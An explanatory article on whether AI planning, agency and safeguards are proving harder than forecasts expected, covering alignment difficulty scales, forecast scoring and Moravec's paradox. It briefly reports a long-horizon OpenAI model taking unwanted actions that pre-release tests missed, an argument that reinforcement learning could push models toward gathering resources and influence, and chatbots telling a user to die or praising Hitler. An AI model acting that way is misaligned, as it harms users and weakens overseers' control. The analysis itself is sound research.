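# Long-term planning, agency and robust safeguards in AI, and whether they are proving easier or harder than expected

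## What it means for an AI problem to be easier or harder than expected

Long-term planning, agency and robust safeguards are three problems in artificial intelligence (AI) that researchers have long considered hard. Long-term planning means carrying through a task of many dependent steps, called a long-horizon task, in which early choices determine what is possible later. In a kitchen renovation, for example, a builder who tiles a wall before the electrician has run the cables will have to remove tiles, and may not discover the mistake for weeks. Agency is the capacity to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. An assistant can explain how airline refunds work without acting as an agent, but to get a refund on its own it has to find the booking, fill in the form and try another route if the airline refuses. A safeguard is any measure that stops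 an AI system from giving dangerous help or taking forbidden actions, and a robust one keeps working when someone tries to defeat it. A safeguard that stops nearly everyone is still not robust if an easy way around it is public knowledge, like a bicycle lock that can be opened with a ballpoint pen.

Most of the systems in question are language models, which take in text and compute a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Developers train them in two broad stages. In the first, the training procedure runs through an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make each word that actually came next slightly more likely. This gives the model wide knowledge but doesn't train it for a particular task. The second stage relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure adjusts it towards whatever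 scored higher. The score may come from people comparing answers, from another model rating answers against written principles, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

Developers increasingly look for improvements in the second stage, the refinement that follows the initial training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's article on the international scientific assessment of the same name. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that pure text prediction produces a predictor, not an agent, and that the pressure towards agency comes from reinforcement learning in this second stage.

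### Ability and safety

Planning and agency each pose two problems. The capability problem is getting a system to do something at all, and the safety problem is keeping a system that can do it from causing harm. Safeguards are part of the safety problem. So is alignment, the match between what a system tries to do and what its developers or users intend. Alignment with the user is not enough for safety, because a perfectly obedient system would also help a user who wanted to poison someone.

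In a survey of hard problems in AI, Garfinkel, Leech and colleagues (2024) further divide safety problems into assurance, which concerns worst-case performance and the harm done by unreliable systems, and alignment, which concerns competent systems that pursue the wrong goals. They also note that industry already pays well for work on capabilities, and that faster progress there leaves less time to solve the other problems. When an ability arrives earlier than expected, the matching safety problem therefore becomes harder in one sense, because the people working on it have less time than they had planned for.

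Long-term planning has a more direct effect, because a longer task gives a system more chances to take an unwanted action. Suppose a system takes such an action at random once in every 10,000 steps. The chance of at least one is about 1% over a task of 100 steps and about 63% over a task of 10,000 steps. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's account of limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, describes a similar effect. The model could work on difficult open-ended problems, but its persistence also gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. After seeing failures that its pre-release tests had not caught, OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and then partly restored access.

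Oversight also gets harder as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. Training itself may also do damage. Hubinger gives the example of a model trained to run a business for long-run profit, which would earn its score partly by gathering resources and influence. He is reasoning from incentives more than from observation, since he says developers were doing little training of this kind when he wrote.

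### Four measures of difficulty

People who call a problem hard may mean any of four things. The problem may take a lot of calendar time, counted from the day somebody poses it to the day somebody solves it. It may take a lot of research effort, usually measured in person-years (one person working full time for a year). The solution may have a high running cost, which is the price each time someone uses it. Or the problem may have a low ceiling, meaning that the best result anyone can reach, however much they spend, falls short of a full solution.

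How hard a problem is often depends on whether we measure the time taken to solve it or the computation needed to run the solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives an example from the history of neural networks, the layered systems on which language models are built. Each unit in such a network passes its signal through a simple function. For the first decades, most networks used an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid, which transmits the training signal badly through many layers. Its replacement, ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU works much better and takes very little computation, yet researchers took decades to find, test and adopt it.

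A safeguard can be hard to put into practice even when it requires no new discovery. A company could prevent a great deal of harm by having a trained person read every AI answer before it went out, but it would have to pay for each review, and users would have to wait.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody will have a hundred years or unlimited retries to solve the difficulties he lists in aligning AI. He does not claim that any of them would be impossible for human science under those conditions, so showing that alignment is possible in principle does not rebut his argument.

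### What counts as an expectation

"Harder than expected" compares an outcome with a forecast, so the forecast has to be written down beforehand. Memory is a poor substitute, because people forget what they once found plausible and repeat the failed predictions they find most amusing. In a 2023 document, Anthropic recalled that in 2019 it had seemed possible that handling several media, logical reasoning, speed of learning, transfer between tasks and long-term memory would each be a "wall" for AI, and added that several of these walls, including the first two, had since fallen. This is useful testimony about expectations in 2019, but it can't be scored because it includes no probabilities or dates.

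A scorable forecast attaches a probability to a statement that will turn out clearly true or false by a given day. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that then happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on it, and 0.64 if it fails to happen. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The squaring has a purpose. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the score to expect is

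(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. The second term is the randomness of the event itself, which nobody can remove. One result proves little, because things with a 20% chance do happen, so a fair verdict requires many forecasts.

Even a well-kept record of forecasts has gaps, because some forecasts concern outcomes that nobody has yet observed. Hubinger reports that in early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophic misalignment from text prediction alone at 5 to 10%, and that by late 2025 he had lowered it to between 1 and 5%. Both estimates are dated, but neither can be given a Brier score without an observed outcome. A deeper limitation is that forecasts usually name dates, and the date when a problem is solved depends on both how hard it is and how much money goes into it. If investment grows tenfold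 and a problem is solved five years early, it may still have taken as much work as the forecaster expected.

### Olah's scale

In 2023, Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, posted on Twitter the best-known diagram of the range of opinion on how hard alignment is. It shows a line marked trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Curves above the line show how different camps distribute probability across these levels of difficulty. Anthropic had published the underlying idea in its *Core views* that March, as a spectrum from very easy to impossible.

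At the trivial end of the scale, existing methods are more or less enough, and the remaining problems are misuse and carelessness. The next level, the steam engine, represents hard engineering that proceeds by trial and repair. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes, which pumps had not needed, and by some accounts he drove it into a wall. Hubinger places alignment at one of these two levels if the only task is to train away bad behaviour that people can easily detect.

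Apollo, the American programme that landed people on the Moon, stands for a problem that is clear in outline but needs a vast organised effort. P versus NP is an open question in mathematics about whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. For instance, checking a completed school timetable for clashes is easy, but finding a timetable without any may take far longer, though nobody has proved that it must. On this scale, P versus NP stands for a problem that needs a new idea, where a larger budget might not help. The last mark on the scale is for a problem that has no solution.

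The steam engine label is ambiguous. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay from the turn of 2026, objects that even this level of difficulty would leave humanity in great danger, because Cugnot could fit brakes after the crash, while the builders of a superintelligent system might get no second attempt. A commenter replied that the label could mean either that the safety problems resemble those of steam engines or that they take the same total effort, and that Olah's axis makes most sense as a count of person-hours. If the label refers to total effort, the essay's objection is an argument for rating alignment as harder than the steam engine.

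Sammy Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, tried to be more exact. He defines alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort of bringing a system's behaviour into line with human values well enough to deal with the risks, and ranks ten levels by the technique that would suffice. He notes that the ranking is ordinal, so level eight is harder than level seven by an unknown amount. Olah's line has the same weakness. It also omits running cost, and its marks measure different things. Between the steam engine and Apollo, the main change is the amount of work. P versus NP adds the wait for an insight, and "impossible" concerns whether the problem can be solved at all.

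### Person-years on the scale

In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Roger Dearnaley (2026) tried to assign numbers to the marks. The figures are Fermi estimates, rough products of guessed quantities, and language models produced nearly all of them at his request.

| Field | What the estimate covers | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | Safety work only, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
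| Rocketry up to Apollo | All US work and the foreign work that fed it, 1903 to 1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | Mathematicians' work since 1971, problem still open | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety | All work since 2001, unfinished | 3,600–27,000 |

Boiler inspectors' work makes up about two thirds of the steam total, while the science of thermodynamics accounts for only 500 to 1,200 person-years. The Apollo figure, roughly 3.5 million person-years, covers the whole program and not just its safety, because Dearnaley saw no good way to separate the two. That choice must explain some of the hundredfold gap between the first two rows.

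Dearnaley asks what state each field was in after as much work as AI safety has had. Steam safety passed 3,600 person-years around 1870, when the safety valve was in use and boiler inspection was under way, and 27,000 after 1895, when the work was nearly or already finished. Rocketry passed the same totals in 1945 and about 1954, when most informed observers would have put a Moon landing decades away or more. Dearnaley judges that AI safety is behind steam safety and ahead of rocketry at those points, so he places alignment between the two in difficulty. Others in the field dispute this.

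These person-year estimates may be accurate to within a factor of ten. The steam table lists 10,000 to 20,000 person-years for inspectors, but 500 to 1,500 inspectors working over 45 years comes to 22,500 to 67,500. For AI safety, Anthropic's Claude models gave estimates between 3,800 and 12,600, while OpenAI's ChatGPT ranged from 3,500 to 26,000 across three attempts. Dearnaley found no clear reason for the disagreement, so the final range uses the lowest and highest figures plus an allowance for research into how language models learn. A stricter definition of who counts as a safety researcher should not raise the low end of the estimate, but it did, giving a range of 5,000 to 7,500.

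The share of the work already done is a larger uncertainty, and counting past effort can't resolve it. Dearnaley's gut feeling is about 10%, which would make the whole job 36,000 to 270,000 person-years. If the share is 1%, the upper end rises to 2.7 million, close to the figure for Apollo.

The P versus NP row shows the problem with measuring difficulty in person-years. It has the least effort so far of any entry in the table, and Dearnaley's guess for the eventual total, 6,000 to 60,000, overlaps with steam engine safety, although P versus NP is two marks further along Olah's line. Few people can work on it usefully, and a crash programme would mostly hire people who cannot. If alignment is like that, most of the person-years so far may have produced only a preliminary survey, and the next thousand could achieve as little, or one of them could produce the equivalent of ReLU. Dearnaley doubts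 that alignment is like that, because safety in most fields comes from many layers of precautions and patches. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) likewise predicts that safety will come from several imperfect defences and a lot of work on infrastructure, rather than a single brilliant idea. If they are right, person-years are a fair unit for the remaining work, though a year of boiler inspection would still count the same as a year spent on thermodynamics.

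## How earlier predictions about which problems would fall first have fared

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1966 Seymour Papert, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned a summer project in which students would build much of a visual system. The final goal was for it to name the objects in a picture. Programs did not match people at labelling photographs on a large standard test until about 2015. Chess fell first, even though it had been expected to take up to ten years and the vision project was planned for one summer.

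Since 2016, researchers have collected forecasts with dates and probabilities for dozens of AI tasks. Enough of those dates have passed to score the forecasts, which gives a better picture of how well forecasters do in general than two famous failures can.

### The 2016 expert survey

In 2016 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system for it in less than a year.

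Patrick Levermore (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers six and a half years later by looking for public evidence that a system had done each task. Because the definition allowed a year for the work, he scored the experts on what they had expected within five and a half years. They had expected about nine tasks to become feasible, and by his count ten had, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if every predicted date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been closer by the same factor. As a group, the researchers were about right on the general speed of progress.

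The table shows eight of the 32 tasks, with dates in years after the survey.

| Task | 10% chance | Even chance | 90% chance | Feasible by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at StarCraft | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 3 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Get high marks for a school essay | 2 | 7 | 15 | No |
| Write good Python code | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
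| Transcribe speech as well as people | 5 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Produce a top-forty song | 5 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Win the Putnam competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | No |

AI had come close on some of the tasks marked "no". AlphaStar, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, outranked 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019, but the task was to beat the best ones. AI managed the school essay almost immediately after Levermore's post. OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 two weeks later, and the newsletter Planned Obsolescence said in 2023 that GPT-4 does fairly well even in college classes.

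By August 2026 the even-chance date had arrived for 28 of the 32 tasks, including every task in the table except the Putnam, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates. AI has nevertheless already succeeded at the Putnam, some 25 years before its even-chance date. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90.

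Two versions of the scoring give different Brier scores for the experts. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, on the AI Impacts blog, gives 0.19, while the other version gives 0.21. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the experts had stated, so a task whose 10% date fell before the cut-off and whose 50% date fell after it counted as 10%. He rounded forecasts below 10% up to 10%. This produces 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one of 90%. With the outcomes in his table, the score is 0.2125, so 0.21 is the better figure. Changing whether a single 10% forecast is counted as having come true would move the score by 0.025, which is enough to explain the gap, though neither version gives a reason for it.

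The rounding also makes the experts' score considerably worse. Giving each of the 32 tasks a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215, practically the same as the experts, though nobody could have known that share in 2016.

Levermore tested whether the experts knew which tasks would come first by shuffling their forecasts among the tasks, which worsened the score to 0.31. He shuffled them only once, and that shuffle scored worse than average. When 10 of 32 tasks become feasible in time, a forecast of *q* assigned to a random task has an expected score of (*q* − 0.3125)² + 0.215, which averages 0.27 over the 32 rounded forecasts. So the experts did have some sense of the order, but less than the comparison with 0.31 suggests. Of the eight tasks they gave at least a 50% chance of being feasible in time, four were, compared with six of the other 24.

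Levermore concludes that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. AI had not achieved four tasks the experts thought likely: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and laundry. Of the six tasks it had achieved that they thought unlikely, five involve language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, two kinds of question answering, and explaining its own moves in a game.

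The experts' answers are also less precise than they look. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median even-chance date was a round ten years away, so those tasks can't be ranked against one another. The answers depended on the wording of the question too. Respondents asked to name the year when a top-forty song would have an even chance put it ten years away, but the median answer was 27.5% when the question was how likely such a song was within ten years.

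AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Planned Obsolescence, the experts did worse the second time. They predicted that AI would take years to write a high school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert, but systems that could do so arrived within months.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores. Between 60 and 70 forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

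MATH is a set of free-response problems from US competitions for the best high school mathematicians. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on it, and the best model in 2021 scored 6.9%. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from school level to professional exams. Guessing earns 25%, and experts in each subject would get about 90%. Something-Something v2 is a set of short videos of people handling objects. The program has to name the action, such as pushing an object from left to right, so it must follow the movement and can't rely on what the object looks like.

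The fourth test measures robustness using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as ships, frogs and lorries. In the attacked version, an opponent may change the colour values of every pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that people hardly notice. The score is the share of pictures the program still labels correctly after the opponent makes the most damaging changes it can.

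| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result in June 2022 | A later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 69.6% (June 2023) |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 86.4% (2023) |
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 77.3% (June 2025) |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 70.4% | 66.6% | about 74% (2024) |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, and the other two results were near the edge of what they had thought plausible. They had expected a score of 52% on MATH in June 2025, but the best system almost reached that three years early. OpenAI reported 94.8% for its o1 model in September 2024.

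The size of the MATH surprise was partly due to chance timing. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematics, and Google published the result on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic. Scores on such tests can stay flat for a year and then jump, so how accurate a fixed-date forecast looks can depend on whether the date falls before or after a jump.

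Another possible explanation is that the forecasters were paid only about $20 a question on average, and the website limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without those limits. Its members put 50.3% at roughly the 75th percentile of what they expected for 2026, four years later.

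Steinhardt found the result on pictures altered to fool a model somewhat worrying, because the only test about safety was also the only one to fall short of its forecast. One benchmark is too little evidence that safety lags behind ability, though others have since cited it as a sign of this. The shortfall was under four points, and the level forecast for June 2022 arrived about a year late. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models, and the best was a 2023 model that scored 70.69%. Scores on the video test, which has nothing to do with safety, have since risen more slowly. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a video model from Meta, reached 77.3%, a gain of two points in three years, while the best score on altered pictures rose by about seven points in two years.

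Accuracy on the attacked pictures also has a ceiling well below 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too, because some attacks change a picture so much that the original label no longer fits. The gap the paper reports between ordinary and attacked performance is more telling. The best programs label nearly 100% of the untouched pictures correctly, but when the paper appeared they managed barely more than 70% under attack. This gap is good evidence that robustness to this attack is hard, but weak evidence about whether it is harder than people expected. A later section considers whether the result carries over to chatbot safeguards.

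The forecasts improved in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his own predictions, registered in July 2022. The true result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, with a median below the score Steinhardt thought two existing methods would reach if combined.

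*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the contest as showing that AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on general forecasting questions) both underestimated progress. The claim about experts goes beyond the first year's data, since hardly any experts had registered a forecast. Steinhardt was relying on hallway conversations and his own surprise. When experts recorded numerical forecasts in 2022, they were more accurate than the generalists.

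### The tournament and the olympiad bet

The largest comparison between the two groups comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the forecasts for those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened on the four AI benchmarks. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text.

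| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, which suggests that a general timidity about technology doesn't explain their underestimates of AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

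Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. It also found no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the risk from AI or other threats by 2100. An accurate forecast of progress on the MATH benchmark is therefore not a reason to trust or dismiss the forecaster's view of the long run.

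The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each, was also the subject of a public bet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *AGI Ruin* appears in the previous section, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, so they looked for a near-term event on which their predictions differed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance to an AI winning gold at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

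Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility, which Christiano counted in bits, with each bit doubling one person's weight relative to the other's. Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. The stakes were unequal because both thought a win unlikely, so the lack of one would be only weak evidence in Christiano's favor.

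In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold, according to the company's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Christiano accepted that he had lost. Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% was closer than Christiano's 8%, but both did worse on this one question than a coin toss would have. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.71 and 0.85, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

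Several mathematicians had objected to the terms when Christiano posted them. One argued that special programs could already solve most geometry problems and many inequalities, so in a lucky year such as 2015 a machine might collect 35 points without the insight that the hardest problem requires. Christiano largely agreed. He was more confident in predicting that AI had less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and OpenAI's model solved the first five problems but failed on the sixth. However, it was a general language model that wrote out proofs, with no separate solver for each type of problem, so it did not reach 35 points in the way the objectors had described.

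### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to make forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents were not representative of the field. Most worked in AI or had studied it, usually for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

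| Test | What it involves | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Problems that take mathematicians hours or days | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

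The median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and for RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the level set by human experts. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about 7 points too high, while those for OSWorld and Cybench were nearly 13 and 20 points too low. The Cybench error was about twice as large as the 2022 error on MMLU, but much smaller than the 38-point error on MATH. Epoch AI judged the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the result was 66.3%, but a later correction doubled the error.

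In December 2024, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's 24% score on FrontierMath was already higher than the median respondent before the announcement had expected for the end of 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) shows that later entries were generally more bullish, so part of the accuracy on mathematics came from people who had seen o3's result and adjusted their forecasts.

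Forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. The median respondent expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. OpenAI raised its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which respondents had given a 30% chance. Many had doubted that a model could give useful help to people with only basic training. Respondents also overestimated public worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

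Some forecasters expected everything to happen sooner than it did. *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the year. It also graded a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and none did.

The most detailed forecast that can now be checked is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligent systems by the end of 2027. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened. Progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

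The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. The 15 individual predictions have a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first, which produced the lower figure. Results also varied widely between categories. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted. The length of coding task that models could complete was either on pace or a third behind, depending on which of two curves is used; there are two because the graph published in 2025 contained an error. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind, mainly because the project had overestimated the initial speed-up.

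The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model got 74.5%. AI Digest's respondents had also predicted too high a score on this test. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained the shortfall, since it put the error rate at 5 to 10%. In February 2026, however, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so a model without inside knowledge of the tests would have little room to score above 84%. Faulty tests probably account for part of what looked like slow progress in coding.

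The members of the AI Futures Project pushed back their expected dates after a year in which AI mostly moved more slowly than in their scenario. The next errors were underestimates of progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March, its author's mid-January forecast for the length of software tasks that models can complete already looked too conservative.

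### Order and speed

The 2016 experts' total was close partly because their errors cancelled out, with language and code arriving earlier than they predicted and games and robots later. Their predictions of order can be tested by pairing each of the ten tasks that had become feasible by 2023 with each of the 22 that had not, which gives 220 pairs from Levermore's table. The experts had given the feasible task the earlier date in 105 pairs, the later date in 57, and the same date in 58. Excluding ties, they were right 65% of the time, somewhat better than chance. The Putnam result will have lowered that figure, because they had dated only one of the 32 tasks later than the Putnam.

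The forecasters of 2021 made a similar mistake on a smaller scale. In the first year, scores on MMLU rose by 24 points, when they had expected 13, and scores on MATH rose by 43, when they had expected 6.

Forecasters in the 2025 survey did well mostly at predicting the speed of progress. A respondent could do well by extending five existing trends for twelve months, without judging which untouched problem would see progress next. When the surveys covered different kinds of task, forecasters tended to predict dates that were too late for written work a computer can do alone and too early for anything that needs machinery, such as folding shirts or capturing carbon. The sample is too small for me to call this a law, and video games, which need no machinery, are an exception.

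Hardly any of these questions concerned safety, though those about adversarially altered images did in a narrow way. OpenAI's risk ratings measure how much harm a model's abilities could do, not how well anyone can prevent it. The closest to a forecast about behaviour is in AI 2027, which predicted that by late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The AI Futures Project lists a possible counterexample from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", though users' prompts contributed.

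## Why some AI problems fell before others

The dates experts gave in the 2016 survey were mostly too late for written work and too early for laundry. There are at least four testable explanations for the order in which AI problems have fallen. One is that the skills evolution has refined longest are the hardest to build. Another is that a task becomes easy once there are many examples of people doing it. A third is that tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably fall first. The fourth is that systems perform well in typical cases long before they perform well in the worst case.

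Five cases can disprove some of these claims but are too few to establish any of them. School competition mathematics fell between 2021 and 2024, when the best score on the MATH benchmark rose from 6.9% to 94.8%. Go fell in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Video generation fell in February 2024, when OpenAI showed Sora, a model that could produce clips of up to a minute from a written description. Attacked images, which an opponent has altered slightly to fool a program, remain unsolved, and in 2024 the best program still got about a quarter of them wrong.

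Folding laundry is a partly solved problem. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French company Gobano Robotics that folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours. The company claims a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's pace. Mixed clothing is harder. Weave's robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, but remote staff still step in during a load, according to Physical Intelligence (2026), the robotics company that supplies the model.

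### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. People now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that seeing and moving rest on a billion years of evolution, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and only seems difficult because people haven't yet mastered it.

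The results in Go, mathematics and laundry were what Moravec would have expected, though he wrote long before any of them. He already knew that machines played checkers well and moved about badly, so he was not forecasting the general pattern. Programs matched people at labelling ordinary photographs in about 2015, a year before AlphaGo's victory, which counts against him because sight is hundreds of millions of years older than Go. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), points out that most of the ideas behind this breakthrough predate Moravec's book, but researchers didn't have graphics processors to run them on.

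Narayanan's main complaint is that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but AI researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs. Suppose 100 tasks divide evenly into four groups: easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people and easy only for machines. Across all 100, difficulty for people is uncorrelated with difficulty for machines. Without the first two groups, 50 tasks remain, and every one that is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

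This is a strong objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, but a weaker one to the claim about evolution, which concerns the age of a skill. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, makes that claim more precise. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store the settings of a brain with about 100 trillion connections. Evolution must therefore have shaped how the brain learns and left the learning itself to each lifetime. It would have shaped this learning best for skills that are both old and important for reproduction.

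Erdil also suggests roughly measuring how much evolution has optimized a skill by comparing an average person with the best people who have had the same amount of training. The wider the gap, the earlier AI should be able to do the task. He expected AI to manage the reasoning parts of mathematics, software engineering and novel writing before plumbing and surgery. Seven months later an AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people who thought examples or checking mattered most could have expected that too.

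### Human examples

Perhaps machines learn whatever people have recorded in bulk, and how long ago a skill evolved matters little. Researchers were already explaining the success of machine translation this way by 2009. People translate documents every day for their own purposes, which leaves a huge supply of matched texts. The claim also fits video generation, since the web holds so much video. Moravec's account fits that case less well, because a convincing clip depends on how things look and move, which his account predicts should be hard for machines to learn.

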